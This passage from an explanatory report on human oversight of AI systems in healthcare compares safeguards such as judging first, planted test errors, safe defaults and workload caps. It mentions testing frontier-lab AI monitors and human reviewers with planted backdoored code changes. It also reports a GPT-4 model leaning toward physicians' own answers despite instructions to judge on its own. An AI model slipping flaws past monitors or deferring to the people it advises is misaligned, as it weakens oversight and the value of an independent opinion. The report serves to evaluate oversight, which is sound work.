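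Even so, selective prediction, which hid the misleading scores, gave the best results overall. On the 107 of 135 predictions where the model was mostly right, clinicians made the correct treatment decision 76% of the time without the model, 81% with every score visible and 83% with selective prediction. Weighting these results and those for the other 28 predictions by number gives overall rates of roughly 73%, 75% and 77%.

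The experiment probably overstates how well the measure works. The researchers already knew the diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong prediction and very few right ones. A real system would have to identify its own errors, and an overconfident one would still show many wrong predictions.

An autonomous system creates a similar situation when it escalates only part of a case. Suppose an insulin program sets a patient's overnight dose and leaves the mealtime dose to the nurse. The nurse could mistake a blank mealtime field for a recommendation to give nothing. The screen could instead show "mealtime dose not assessed" and stay open until the nurse enters a decision, though the experiment didn't test this design.

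### Judging first

Supervisors can also record their own view before they see the AI system's. This is meant to keep the system's answer from becoming their starting point, and it doesn't depend on the system detecting its own errors. It is one of several "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reported an experiment with 199 people in which three such designs reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did.

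Later work is less encouraging. Forcing designs can also make people follow correct advice less often, according to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). The most effective ones often frustrate users, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, judging first made almost no difference.

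*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 70 American physicians were randomly assigned to see a customised GPT-4 model's opinion either before or after forming their own. Physicians who judged first scored 75% before they saw the model's opinion and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the opinion first scored 85%. Judging first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 seconds when the opinion came first. Neither the three-point difference in scores nor the 57-second difference in time was statistically significant.

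On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the model's opinion first did significantly better than those who judged first, by 8.9 percentage points. But the model alone scored close to 90%, so its opinion usually helped, and the researchers planted no errors in it. Judging first may therefore lower physicians' scores when the AI is good, but the trial can't show how many errors it would catch when the AI is wrong.

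The trial also found that physicians influenced the model. Physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the model along with the case, and its analysis seemed to lean towards theirs despite instructions to analyse the case independently. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore have the AI system record its answer before it receives the nurse's.

How much time it takes to judge a case before consulting the AI is uncertain. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies on finding nodules in lung scans. It estimated that reading a scan before consulting the AI added about 78 seconds per case, with a plausible range from 58 seconds saved to 213 seconds added. If judging first added one minute to each of a nurse's 40 dose changes, it would take 40 minutes of every shift, so it makes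 more sense for the riskiest changes than for all of them.

Delaying the system's recommendation suits emergencies less well. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested a display that delayed its recommendations for urgent medical decisions. Participants answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared in 103 of the 306 decisions where it would have been correct and 31 of the 102 where it would have been wrong, so they missed good advice about as often as bad.

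Recording a nurse's first judgment also lets a hospital count how often nurses were right at first and then deferred to the program, which it couldn't do from a log of final decisions alone.

### Planting known errors

Hospitals rarely know what share of an AI system's errors their supervisors catch. They could find out by planting errors of their own.

Airports already do this with software that projects pictures of weapons onto X-rays of real bags and then tells screeners whether they spotted them. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this gives screeners feedback they would otherwise lack because real threats are so rare. American clinical laboratories must likewise test samples whose contents only the regulator knows.

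Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose the same test in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* for companies whose AI agents do research. Testers would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. If the monitors flag 90% of the flaws and the reviewers recognise 60% of those, the whole chain catches 54%. Their research group has tested AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in this way, but as of November 2026 neither company had published such a test of its human reviewers.

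Suppose a hospital adds 20 wrong dose changes for invented patients to a nurse's list over a month, and the nurse catches 12. The catch rate, h, is 60%. With n planted errors, a standard 95% interval for the true rate is

[h + z²/2n ± z√(h(1 − h)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If a nurse catches 12 out of 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the nurse's catch rate is 39% to 78%. A hospital that expects nurses to catch 75% of errors therefore couldn't conclude that this nurse falls short. If ten nurses together caught 120 out of 200, the interval would shrink to 53% to 67%, which is precise enough to judge the ward but not any one nurse.

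The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many errors went unnoticed. If the nurse caught 30 real errors in the same month, a 60% catch rate implies that there were about 50 in total and that about 20 reached patients. Given the interval around the catch rate, the number missed could be anywhere from 8 to 48.

These estimates depend on planted errors being as hard to spot as real ones. Pistillo and colleagues note that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the estimates probably overstate performance.

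Planting errors can also make people better at finding real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which students searched screens of letters for rare targets. In one experiment, adding screens with known targets raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms. The benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common, not from feedback alone.

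But when the researchers planted only one of two kinds of target, students got no better at finding the other kind. A hospital that plants only misplaced decimal points may therefore train its nurses to find little else. It should also plant stale sensor readings, ignored messages and doses that are wrong only because of a new blood test, though it can't plant errors that nobody has thought of.

The students' task also differed greatly from ward work. Real targets appeared on one screen in five, and a quarter of all screens were planted. To match that proportion, a nurse with 40 real dose changes would need about 13 planted ones, adding 26 minutes of checking at two minutes each. Planted doses must be impossible to deliver, and the hospital should suspend the exercise when the ward is under strain.

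### Safe defaults

A supervisor who is asleep, overloaded or called away won't notice when an override is needed. A safe default covers that case by ending the system's authority unless a human renews it. It works like the automatic shutdown in a chemical plant, except that a missed renewal triggers it instead of a high temperature.

The University of York's *2.6 Handling change during operation*, a guide for healthcare, lists what a hospital should settle in advance. These include a soft limit, which warns that a handover is coming, and a hard limit, which the system must never cross. The hospital should also define what the system does while staff take over, whether it then switches off or stays on standby, and what must happen before it restarts. The advice is sensible, but the guide presents no evidence that following it prevents harm.

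Stopping an AI system is itself dangerous when a patient or process needs continuous control. For example, a patient gets worse if their insulin or ventilator stops. The people taking over may also be badly prepared because, according to the University of York guide, staff outside the control loop lose track of the situation.

The guide lists three things the system can do during the handover: carry on, hold its output steady, or return to the last output known to be safe. For the man who is eating less, carrying on could mean a fourth dose increase and holding steady would keep the third, so returning to his original dose looks best. But for a patient whose infection has raised their need for insulin, the original dose would be too low.

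A missed renewal is also weak evidence that anything is wrong. Suppose each day brings a 1 in 1,000 chance that a lasting fault arises in a program. After t days without a check, the chance that it is faulty is

1 − 0.999^t

By the earlier override rule, with c at zero, stopping the program is worthwhile once this chance exceeds F/(F + M). F is now the harm of stopping a sound program, and M is the harm prevented by stopping a faulty one. The program should stop after about 10 days of silence if M is 100 times F, as it might be at the reactor, and after about 105 days if M is nine times F.

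No hospital should leave an insulin program unchecked for 105 days. Based on the calculation, if the supervisor doesn't respond, the program should probably call someone else first, since a phone call does far less harm than stopping treatment. The program should stop by itself only if there is some sign of a fault or a safe alternative is ready. Renewals should fall due at different times for different patients, so one missed shift doesn't leave staff calculating every dose on the ward by hand.

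Renewing can also become a habit. If a nurse clicks "renew" 40 times without opening a record, the program keeps running unchecked.

### Training on failures

Training is meant to help supervisors recognise wrong actions. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings made people less likely to absorb an AI system's bias, but the participants were not experts and the medical task was simulated. A similar warning didn't stop an AI tool from misleading clinicians who read knee scans.

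The trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is weak evidence against training. Every physician in it had some training, so it shows that trained people still make automation bias errors but can't show whether training reduces them.

Rehearsing takeovers seems more promising than giving supervisors more lectures, because it also tests whether the controls work and whether someone answers the phone. But training can't give supervisors information that the screen omits, and it goes out of date whenever an update changes how the system fails.

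### Limits on workload

A cap on the number of cases gives supervisors time to check. The best support for a cap comes from the pathology experiment, in which time pressure made errors larger but not more frequent. Other research is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation when short of time and another in which they relied on it less.

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs at an American hospital system that introduced an AI tool. The average radiologist went from reading 5.3 of these scans a month to 10.4, while patients' death rates hardly changed. This is only mildly reassuring, because ten scans a month is a small part of a radiologist's work and death rates are too crude to reveal a few missed clots.

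People may not use the time a cap gives them either. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in a national breast-screening programme spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms that AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified. The AI tool therefore influences how closely they look, though this may be a sensible use of their time.

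A cap also raises staffing costs, since halving a nurse's list from 200 dose changes to 100 doubles the staff required. If the program errs once in 200 actions, errors will be just as rare on the shorter list. A cap is therefore most worthwhile where supervisors clearly can't finish their checks, as with the nurse who had 27 seconds for each change.

### A second reviewer

If two nurses each miss 40% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss 16%. But suppose half of each nurse's misses are errors that the screen doesn't show. Out of 100 errors, 20 are then invisible to both nurses. Each nurse independently misses a quarter of the other 80, so both miss five of them. Together they miss 25 errors, so the second nurse catches 15 extra errors instead of 24.

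Laboratory evidence is mixed on whether a second searcher helps with rare targets. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second searcher helped and one in which they didn't, and warn that adding one may be prohibitively expensive. In the Wilsher case, the senior doctor checked the junior's work and missed the mistake.

Adding a second reviewer can also increase needless overrides. If two nurses each wrongly stop 10% of the system's correct actions and either can override alone, together they will stop 19% if their errors are independent, and fewer if they tend to make the same errors. A second reviewer is most useful when they have information the first lacks, for example from phoning the patient.

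### Interpreting override rates

Many systems already log overrides, so tracking the override rate takes almost no extra work. The rate alone provides little information. The table shows two hypothetical wards, each with 1,000 dose changes and an override rate of 1%.

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose changes | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong changes overridden | 8 | 8 |
| Right changes overridden | 2 | 2 |
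| Missed overrides | 2 | 42 |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 16% |

Ward A has a good program and attentive nurses, while Ward B has neither. Planted errors would expose the difference between the nurses. To compare the programs, an expert could recheck a random 100 of the 990 changes that nobody overrode. The expert would find about four errors in Ward B and usually none in Ward A.

Real override rates are just as ambiguous. In the study of lung scans, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI tool flagged in the first year and 12% in the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues couldn't tell whether the radiologists had learned when the tool was right or had stopped questioning it. Radiologists who rarely moved their cursor over its alerts (8% of the time) and those who often did (45%) rejected the same share of flagged clots, 19%. One group may have been ignoring the tool while the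 other checked it carefully.

Later scans can help settle whether the radiologist or the tool was right, but only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the tool had not flagged, 54% of the later scans showed no clot, according to both the radiologist's reading and the tool. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

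Having an expert settle each disagreement between the AI and its supervisor is more informative. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* cites a study of AI that extracted quality measures from hospital records, in which the human staff were wrong in nearly half of their disagreements with the AI. But this method misses every error the supervisor accepted, so the hospital still needs the random sample.

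Organizations can track how often supervisors agree with an AI system over time. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a design in which image readers review 18 chest X-rays with AI output at each of ten sessions over three months. If agreement rises while the AI system's accuracy stays the same, the readers may be deferring to it more.

If the test list includes right actions as well as planted errors, a hospital can separate a supervisor's skill from their willingness to act. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) used this approach to compare ways of presenting AI output. Let H be the share of wrong actions the supervisor stops and R the share of right ones, and let Z convert each share to a position on the normal curve. Then

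d′ = Z(H) − Z(R)

c = −½[Z(H) + Z(R)]

A supervisor with a higher d′ is better at telling wrong actions from right ones, and one with a higher c is more reluctant to step in. The table lists three hypothetical nurses.

| | Wrong actions stopped | Right actions stopped | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse 1 | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Nurse 2 | 84% | 30% | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Nurse 3 | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 0 |

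Nurses 1 and 3 have the same catch rate but need different help. Nurse 1 can tell good doses from bad as well as Nurse 2 can. So if missed overrides are the greater danger on this ward, the hospital should ask Nurse 1 to act on weaker suspicions. Nurse 3 needs better information or more practice, because the same advice would mostly add needless overrides.

A target for the override rate would be a mistake, because supervisors could meet it by rejecting good actions. People already reject good advice for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment on people's concern for their image. The treatment made participants 4.5 percentage points less likely to follow AI advice, even though they knew it was 85% accurate. The answers they gave instead were right only about 25% of the time.
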